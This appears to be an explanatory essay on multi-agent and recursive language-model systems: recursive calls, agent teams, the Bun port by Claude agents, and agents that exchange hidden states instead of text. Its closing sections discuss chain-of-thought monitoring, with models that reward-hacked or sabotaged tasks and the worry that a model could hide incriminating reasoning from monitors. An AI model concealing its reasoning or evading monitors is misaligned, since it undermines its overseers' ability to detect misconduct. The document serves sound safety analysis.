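### When calling other models helps

Zhang and colleagues tested the system on four kinds of task. In the first, the model answers questions about large collections of code, and in the second, research questions like the one about the festival. In the third, it sorts thousands of trivia questions by type of answer and compares the totals. In the fourth, it lists every pair of users who meet some condition, such as each having asked a question about an abbreviation.

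The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the first three tasks. The score for pairs, also out of 100, penalises both missing and wrong pairs. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran on Claude Opus 4.1, and the other systems used GPT-5.

| System | Code, 23,000 to 4.2M tokens | Research, 6M to 11M tokens | Totals, 131,000 tokens | Pairs, 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
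| Repeated summaries | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| Claude Code, text in a file | 62.0 | 84.0 | 48.0 | 6.5 |
| Recursive, no calls to other models | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Recursive, one level of calls | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Recursive, three levels of calls | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

On the research questions, most of the gain came from storing the text outside the model. OpenCode, another coding agent, scored 94.0 with GPT-5 when it had the documents in a file, slightly higher than any recursive version. A small model, GPT-5-nano, wrote the summaries, which made them a weaker baseline than they might have been.

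Calls to other models mattered more when nearly every line of the text affected the answer. A program can't tell from keywords alone whether a trivia question asks for a person or a place, so a model has to read each one.

The 32,000-token texts for the pairs task fit easily in GPT-5's context window, but GPT-5 alone scored almost zero. In one example, 131 users met the condition, which makes 8,515 pairs. A model working alone has to write out every pair, while a program can generate them from the 131 user IDs. The full list of pairs contains little more information than those IDs, which take about 2,200 bits, roughly as much as a 300-word note.

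With one level of calls, the average cost per question ranged from 11 cents for code to 99 cents for research. Having GPT-5-mini read all the documents for a research question would have cost an estimated $1.50 to $2.75. The typical run was cheaper than asking GPT-5 directly, but a few very long runs raised the average.

### A correct list that the model didn't return

The run with 131 users failed anyway. The root model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, had other models classify the questions in batches of 100, then used code to build the full list of pairs. It then only had to return the variable. Instead it checked the list, repeated the whole classification several times, and wrote out a new answer, which was wrong. The run cost $1.12. The list was still in storage, so the limit on message size did not cause the failure.

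Qwen3-Coder also made hundreds or thousands of calls for simple tasks, even though the researchers had added a warning to its instructions. More levels of calls didn't reliably help it. Its score on the totals task fell from 48 with one level to 26 with two, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to programming errors that spread to the lower levels.

How a problem is split also matters. On a set of long reasoning problems, GPT-5.2 scored 38.7% alone and 50.6% as a recursive system, but its score on the mathematics problems fell from 26.0% to 5.6%. With instructions on how to divide the problems, the recursive system scored 32.0% on mathematics and 65.6% overall. The model had been able to solve many of the pieces but hadn't found a good way to divide the problems on its own.

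### How much each call has to see

Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, prove how far recursion can reduce the context of each call. In their model, a call pauses, passes a sub-problem to a fresh copy of itself, and later receives only the answer. Paused calls can be stored elsewhere, so only the active call has to fit in the context window, which holds S tokens.

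A model with a single context of size S can solve any problem that needs up to about S units of memory if it keeps replacing its history with summaries. No other way of managing a single context does better, and neither does recursion to a fixed depth. If its calls can nest without limit, the model can solve any problem that takes up to about 2^S steps, ignoring constant factors in the exponent.

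The construction resembles Hubinger's proof for weak HCH and requires a similarly large amount of computation unless the system saves answers. The calls may also have to nest exponentially deep.

By this measure, the three levels that Zhang and colleagues tried add nothing to what a good summariser could do. But the theorem assumes that every call can hold the whole input, and recursion doesn't shorten the text a call must read. Their system handles inputs far too long for a single call to hold because programs search the text from outside. In practice, its advantage comes from storage and from each model reading less at once, neither of which the theorem measures.

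Yang and colleagues also trained small models to work out who wins from a given position in 4 × 4 Go. Each call receives a position and returns "win" or "lose". If we ignore the rules about repeated positions, the stones and the player to move take under 27 bits, and the reply takes one bit. The largest context any call needed was 54 tokens. A model that erased finished work and kept summaries needed up to 595 tokens, and one that kept its full record needed 16,356.

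All three models predicted the right winner in more than 96% of ordinary positions. The recursive model reproduced 91.8% of searches correctly in every detail, compared with 71.0% for the model with summaries and 73.4% for the model with the full record. On searches longer than those in training, these figures fell to 38.5%, 5.6% and 1.0%, respectively.

A narrow view can help a model learn the right rule. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses examples such as add(square(double(2)), 1), where only the last digit of each result counts. The call that computes the square receives just "square(4)" and returns 6. A model given the whole record may instead learn to copy a nearby number that happened to match the answer throughout training. With enough examples, both kinds of model do well on problems like those they trained on. But the full-view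 model's performance collapses on records only modestly longer, although it could in principle have learned the same rule as the recursive model.

### Which tasks gain from a team

Many agent products use a lead agent that splits up a job, starts sub-agents with their own contexts, and collects their reports. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared this structure with a single agent and three other kinds of team. In the first, agents work independently and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them. In the second, agents debate as equals. The third combines a lead agent with direct messages between the sub-agents. All five designs had the same tools and prompts and a similar computing budget.

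They used up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on each task. The table shows the average success rates of the best and worst team structures as percentage changes from a single agent's rate.

| Task | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | −2% | −15% |
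| Planning in Minecraft | −39.1% | −70.0% |

Financial analysis suits a team of agents because one can read company filings while another reads the news, and each can report its findings briefly. With a lead agent, the success rate rose from 34.9% to 63.1%.

The Minecraft tasks are mostly short sequences in which each action depends on the last. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks of diorite into place and crafted the wall. A team with a lead agent assigned one agent to research the recipe, a second to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. Looking up the recipe takes one step and every agent can already see the inventory, so the first two agents had nothing useful to add.

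Coordination took up much of the teams' effort. The overhead relative to a single agent was 58% for independent agents, 263% for debate, 285% for a lead agent and 515% for the combined structure. With a fixed budget, this overhead leaves less for the task itself. Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where the single agent succeeded more than 45% of the time.

The formula that Kim and colleagues fitted to these results explains only 37% of the variation in performance, but it correctly predicted the best structure for 87% of the configurations they held back. The evidence is most limited for software and command-line tasks, where they tested each configuration on only 20 problems.

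The study reports that errors were amplified 17.2 times in independent teams and 4.4 times in teams with a lead agent. These numbers estimate the extra work caused by failed coordination, though they are easy to misread as increases in failure rate. The teams' actual failure rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's.

Team size also matters. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that in software development, token use per agent fell until a team had about eight agents and then rose, while total use kept growing.

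### A lead agent with too much to read

In *The Orchestrator's Tax* (2026), Rahul Garg, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, describes a more specific cost that he noticed while using Claude Code. In one session, a lead agent had started four sub-agents to reorganise part of a program. Three of them took about 12, 5½ and 7 minutes, so running them at the same time saved around 12 minutes.

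Two of the sub-agents were working on different files in the same part of the program. Each had to learn that part's structure and testing conventions before it could start, much as Relay's players each had to learn the same puzzle. Garg concluded that the work had been split too finely and that tasks requiring the same understanding should usually go to one agent.

The lead agent then suggested checking on the others. Garg agreed, expecting a short summary, but the tool fetched a sub-agent's entire transcript, tens of thousands of tokens long. A second check did the same. The sub-agents' false starts and raw output had been outside the lead agent's context until these checks copied them in, and they stayed there for every later turn.

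Garg asked the lead agent to review the session, and it judged that these checks used more tokens than the repeated learning. Garg had no token counts for individual calls and treats the ranking as a hypothesis. He now tells the lead agent not to fetch a full transcript for a simple question, and to consider merging tasks before it starts five or more sub-agents at once.

He later found that sub-agents didn't automatically receive the special instructions active in the main session. The lead agent now gives each one the location of the relevant instruction file instead of pasting its text into the message. This keeps the message short, though the sub-agent still has to read the file.

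### Sixty-four agents and an old program

Existing code can hold far more shared knowledge than a lead agent's context. Jarred Sumner used this to port Bun, a program he created to run JavaScript, from 535,496 lines of the programming language Zig in 1,448 files to Rust. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), he reports that up to about 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude worked at once and finished the port in 11 days. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025.

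The average file was about 370 lines long, and an agent could learn what the new version had to do from the old one. Some decisions affected many files, so Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express common Zig patterns in Rust. Claude wrote the conclusions into a guide. Other agents worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory and recorded that in a table. The translating agents could then consult the guide and the table without asking one another.

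After the first translation, nothing worked, and the compiler later reported about 16,000 errors. A program sorted them by location, and each agent took a batch. Nobody had to remember which errors remained, because running the compiler again would produce a new list.

Bun's tests did the same job at the next stage. They contained more than a million checks and were written in TypeScript, so they still worked with the new version. The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days. Two more copies of Claude, instructed to find mistakes, reviewed each change. They saw the changed code but none of the author's reasoning.

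Shared storage also lets workers damage one another's work. Two minutes after the full translation began, one agent ran a command that set aside all unsaved changes in the shared folder. Another restored them, and then a third command discarded changes. Sumner banned such commands and split the agents among four copies of the code, with 16 agents in each.

The port cost about $165,000 at standard prices. Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year. The agents read about 113 tokens for every token they wrote, though 92% of the tokens they read came from a cache of text the system had already processed.

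A port is an unusually favourable case for dividing work because the old program, like the finished proof that Tao's volunteers translated, already contained answers to most of the difficult questions. Agents designing a new program would have to answer those questions first, without an existing million-check test suite.

### Wrong steps and missing facts

Even so, Sumner found 19 faults that the port had introduced. In one, an agent had the original line in front of it and translated it into a Rust check that looked equivalent. But Rust removes that kind of check from the released program, so an action the original line had performed was removed too.

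Another fault arose because a value from the old program never reached the new one. A list of filenames in the old program grew in blocks of 2,048. The agent that translated it put in 64 as a placeholder, with a comment that a later phase should supply the real value, but nobody did. The limit on the number of filenames fell from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit.

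Mistakes of the first kind can build up even when no information is lost. The research group EleutherAI showed this with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. In one test, GPT-3 simplified an arithmetic expression one step at a time, for example by turning (9 × 2 + 7) × 1 − 1 into (18 + 7) × 1 − 1. Each line contained all the information needed to write the next. In a branching test, separate calls worked out which smaller calculations a function required and then combined the results. The table compares the percentage of correct answers with and without splitting.

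| Depth of nesting | Expression, in steps | Expression, direct | Branching, split up | Branching, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.35 | 15.40 | 22.0 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 39.45 | 4.40 | 5.7 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 17.20 | 1.60 | 0.9 | 0.0 |

Splitting helped at every depth, but accuracy fell quickly because one wrong step usually spoiled the result. The share of badly formed answers, such as those with unbalanced brackets, rose from 4.5% to 46.25% in the first test. The individual steps were too hard for GPT-3, and there were too many of them.

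Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, controlled such errors in a much longer task. Their system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes at least 1,048,575 moves. The player moves disks between three pegs one at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Single models usually fail beyond five or six disks (31 or 63 moves).

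MAKER is a hint chain with a very short note. Each agent receives a fixed strategy and the current position, makes one move, and passes on the new position. Each disk is on one of three pegs, so 32 bits are enough to describe the position.

At every step, several agents answer separately until one answer is k votes ahead of any other. Meyerson and colleagues calculate the reliability for a simple case in which an agent is right with probability p and all wrong agents give the same answer. The vote then chooses correctly with probability

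p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

If agents are right 99% of the time, a chain without voting has about one chance in 10^4,577 of making every move correctly. Requiring a lead of three votes raises the chance to 34%, and a lead of four raises it to 99%. MAKER also discards badly formatted replies because they may indicate faulty reasoning. Relatively small models without special training in reasoning were good enough.

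The method depends on the researchers supplying both the strategy and the division into steps. The correct answer must also be the most common one at each step.

A vote can't supply a fact that none of the voters has. Agents who saw only the placeholder in Bun's new code could all have agreed on 64, however many of them voted, but any agent who opened the old file would have found 2,048.

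## Agents that exchange internal states instead of words

An agent that opens a shared file has to read it from the beginning, even if another agent has just read it. The other agent can describe what it found, but it computed far more than it can write down. Since 2024, researchers have built language-model systems in which agents send each other some of the numbers the model computed, instead of words.

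For each token it reads, a transformer computes a list of numbers called the hidden state, which every layer updates. After the last layer, the model uses the hidden state to assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary, then picks one and feeds it back in as the next input. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most 17 bits. A hidden state of 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers takes up 65,536 bits, almost 4,000 times as many. By that measure, one hidden state could replace about ten 300-word notes.

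### Why the raw size is misleading

Slightly rounding the numbers in a hidden state rarely changes what a model writes next, so many possible hidden states amount to the same message. The numbers also tend to vary together. Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Cache-to-Cache* for the attention cache, where a transformer stores a key and a value for every token. The keys determine which earlier tokens a later token draws on, and the values hold the information it draws. Each layer of the Qwen3 models stores 1,024 numbers for each token's key and 1,024 for its value. Effective rank is roughly the number of independent directions in which these vectors vary. In the model that received messages, it averaged 388 for keys and 532 for values.

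*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) gives a theorem on how much text is needed to express a model's hidden states. Expressing m hidden states of d numbers each takes a number of tokens at least proportional to dm/log |V|, where |V| is the size of the vocabulary. For Qwen3-8B, whose hidden states have 4,096 numbers, the paper gives a figure of 377 tokens per hidden state. That corresponds to three distinguishable values for each number, or about 6,500 bits per hidden state, a tenth of the raw size. This is a theoretical capacity, which assumes that the model can combine meaningful directions freely. The theorem doesn't measure how much information a model actually puts into a hidden state.

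A hidden state may also contain nothing the receiver couldn't compute itself. If two copies of a model have the same question, a hidden state that one computes from the question gives the other no new information about the answer, by the data-processing inequality. Receiving it can still save the other copy a long computation.

### A model that feeds back its own hidden state

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, introduced Coconut, which reuses hidden states within a single model. A model that reasons in text turns its last hidden state into a token before the next step. Coconut instead feeds the hidden state directly back to the first layer. After a fixed number of these steps, the model switches back to text and answers.

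A model can keep several options open in a hidden state, but it has to choose one when it writes a step in words. In one puzzle with invented words, the model had to trace a path from "Alex" through a network of categories. Hao and colleagues made it continue in words after each hidden step and recorded the probability of each continuation. After one step, the most likely was "lempus", at 33%. After two, it was "rorpus", at 87%, which the model could reach only through one of the other first choices. A model that had written "lempus" first would have had to backtrack to reach "rorpus".

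All the experiments used GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The table shows the model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics and the path puzzles, and how many tokens and hidden steps it used.

| Method | Maths, % | Steps | Paths, % | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9 | 25.0 | 77.5 | 49.4 |
| Coconut | 34.1 | 8.2 | 97.0 | 14.2 |
| Coconut's training, no hidden steps | 21.6 | 2.3 | 95.5 | 8.2 |
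| Answer only | 16.5 | 2.2 | 76.7 | 8.2 |

The third row suggests that most of the gain on the path puzzles came from Coconut's training schedule rather than the wider channel. Training starts with written reasoning and replaces it with hidden steps, one step at a time. When the researchers removed the written steps without replacing them, the model still solved 95.5% of the puzzles.

The hidden states did help in mathematics. Another control replaced them with identical "pause" tokens, which give the model extra time to compute but carry no results from one step to the next. This control scored 24.1%, ten points below Coconut, and written reasoning scored higher than both.

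Hidden steps are also hard to train. Without the gradual schedule, Coconut scored 14.4% in mathematics, less than a model that answered immediately. Each hidden step depends on the one before, so training has to run them in order, whereas a model learning from a finished text can process all the steps at once. A later method, CODI, trains a model to match some of the hidden states of a teacher that writes out its reasoning. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) rebuilt both methods on newer models, the largest being Qwen3-4B.

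### Handing over the whole cache

LatentMAS, built by Zou and colleagues, extends this to a team. Four copies of one model act as planner, critic, refiner and solver. Each of the first three takes up to 80 hidden steps and then passes its attention cache to the next, which places it in front of its own. Only the solver produces text. In Qwen3-8B, the cache is about 1.2 million bits per token or hidden step.

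No copy needs extra training. A last-layer hidden state has a different statistical pattern from the inputs the first layer normally receives, so the system multiplies it by a fixed matrix to correct the difference. This correction raised accuracy by 2.3 to 5.3 points on three tests.

These are Qwen3-8B's averages over nine tests of mathematics, science, medicine, common sense and programming:

| Arrangement | Accuracy, % | Seconds per run |
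|---|---|---|
| One agent | 66.3 | 538 |
| Four agents exchanging text | 73.4 | 2,933 |
| Four agents exchanging internal states | 74.8 | 896 |

Using a team of agents added about seven points to accuracy, and replacing the team's text with internal states added just over one more. The clearer benefit is speed, since the first three agents no longer write long messages. The accuracy gain is also uncertain on some tests. For example, the score on a set of 30 competition problems rose from 53.3% to 56.7%, a difference of one problem.

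With Qwen3-14B, accuracy peaked at 40 to 80 hidden steps and then levelled off or fell. If the size of the channel had been limiting the team's accuracy, more steps should have kept improving it.

Zou and colleagues call the handover lossless and prove that the next agent produces the same output as if it had processed the previous agent's material itself. The next agent doesn't have to repeat that computation, but its attention still has to cover the whole cache, which grows with each agent. Wider messages therefore don't remove the limit on how much an agent can read.

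### Translating between different models

A model can't directly use a cache from a model with different layers and training. *Latent-Lens* (2026) notes that LatentMAS requires identical models. *Beyond tokens* (2026) compares three kinds of internal message and finds that those that hold more information work between fewer models. Embeddings, the vectors that represent individual tokens, require only a shared embedding table but leave out the model's intermediate work. Hidden states include some of that work but require a similar architecture, and a full cache holds the most information.

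Cache-to-Cache handles the differences between models by training small networks to convert one model's cache into the other's format. Both models read the same question. At each layer, a network converts the first model's cache and combines it with the second's, and a trained switch controls which layers use the result. The method pairs the two models' layers from the last one backward. Fu and colleagues made this work between models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families.

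In one set of tests, Qwen2.5-0.5B helped Qwen3-0.6B. The averages over four sets of multiple-choice questions show roughly what that help consisted of.

| What Qwen3-0.6B had | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| No help | 37.0 |
| Further training, no partner | 41.5 |
| Text from Qwen2.5-0.5B | 42.6 |
| Cache from a copy of itself | 46.4 |
| Cache from Qwen2.5-0.5B | 48.0 |

Exchanging caches scored more than five points higher than exchanging text. But caches from a second copy of Qwen3-0.6B, which contained no additional knowledge, scored only 1.6 points lower than caches from a different model. The comparison with text is also uneven, because the translator was trained on 500,000 examples and had 478 million parameters, almost as many as the model receiving the caches, while the text exchange had no training.

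On one test, an exchange by text took 1.6 seconds and an exchange by cache took 0.45 seconds. The first model took 1.3 seconds to write its 80-token message, while merging the caches took 0.09 seconds.

A much weaker partner can mislead a stronger model through its cache, as it can through text. Each new pair of models also needs its own translator. *StateBridge* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids training one by calculating a rotation that fits the sender's hidden states to the receiver's inputs, and was tested on four models from two families. *Selective and Hybrid-State Communication for Latent Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) sends only selected parts of the newly computed cache and reports that performance largely holds up, which is more evidence that much of a cache is redundant. It also extends LatentMAS to hybrid models by also passing on the running summaries that their linear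 layers keep.

### Why written reasoning can be read

In Ought's version of oversight, anyone could check the work by reading the messages between workers, but nobody can read a list of 4,096 numbers that way. Christiano proposed searching for dangerous messages in advance when overseers see only a few words. That search is also infeasible here, because a single hidden state has about 10^19,728 possible values.

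Fu and colleagues list privacy as a possible advantage, because models can exchange caches without exposing their content as text. But this also means an overseer can't read the content.

Even a model working alone has a channel that people can read, and *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why. In a transformer, the attention cache lets each token draw on earlier ones, but information moves only from lower layers to higher ones, so a result from the last layer can get back to the first only as a written token. A calculation with too many successive steps for one pass through the layers must therefore use the chain of thought, the text a model writes before it answers, as working memory. People can usually understand this text because models learn language from people.

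So far, that has helped researchers catch misconduct. Models that exploited flaws in their training or sabotaged a task have often written that they planned to. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading the chain of thought can be far more effective than watching only a model's actions and outputs.

Coconut and LatentMAS remove the restriction that this argument depends on, because their hidden states go from the last layer back to the first without becoming words. Some of the content can be recovered. Hao and colleagues decoded one hidden step in a word problem and found intermediate results of the calculation, and LatentMAS has a debug mode that turns hidden steps into text. But the next agent works from the hidden states themselves, which may contain information the text leaves out.

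### Doubts about the written record

The argument shows that some reasoning must appear in text when a task is hard enough, but that text may not include the incriminating part. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a chain of thought can look harmless while the harmful reasoning stays in the hidden states, and that some dangerous actions may need little reasoning. Models could also start using words in ways that people don't understand, especially if training rewards only correct answers.

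*Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary from September 2026, compares the chain of thought to a conspirator's notebook. A conspirator who knows the police read her notebook can still use it to write down train times, and leave out why she is travelling. A model could likewise write down only the innocent parts of a plan.

Mickens (2026), in *The Implications of Linguistic Illegibility for LLM Security*, argues that security based on what a model writes about its own thinking can never be completely reliable, because the model computes with numbers and only translates them into language. He recommends rules that work without reading the model's reasoning, such as tracking all the data a model produces and keeping that data out of specified parts of a computer system.

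### How much leading models still write down

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that leading models were bad at shaping their written reasoning on request, which suggested that they would also be bad at hiding things in it. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra six months later. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes passages from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reporting that Astra followed such requests in 60.9% of its medium-length chains of thought, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's chains of thought also revealed less about misconduct than those of earlier models.

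Astra still needed text for hard problems. When OpenAI gave it a hidden mathematical side task, a monitor that checked its reasoning and actions for unrelated mathematics always detected it. The UK AI Security Institute found that Astra could solve much longer mathematics problems without written reasoning than earlier GPT models, though some of the problems may have been in its training data.

Astra's design added to the concern. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that the model used "recurrent depth", in which a model runs its hidden state through the same layers more than once before it writes a token, so it can do more steps that don't appear in its text. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replying that the depth of Astra's computation is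 within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, Astra can do at most about twice as many successive steps per token as GPT-4 could in 2023, and long reasoning still has to pass through text.

OpenAI attributed the loss of visibility to Astra's greater ability, while the commentary argued that the drop was too large for that alone to explain it. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models do more without written reasoning when their base models predict text better, and also after some changes in architecture. OpenAI expects more capable models to be harder to monitor through their chains of thought, so the written channel could become less informative even if nobody replaces it with hidden states.

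Training may be able to reverse some of the loss. Bakker and Anwar's *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a method that rewards a model when its chain of thought has high mutual information with its output, so that reading the chain of thought helps predict the output. The method made monitoring easier in three models whose written reasoning had become less revealing, including one that had learned to compress it. The paper leaves open whether the improvement would survive further training or a model that tries to evade its monitor.
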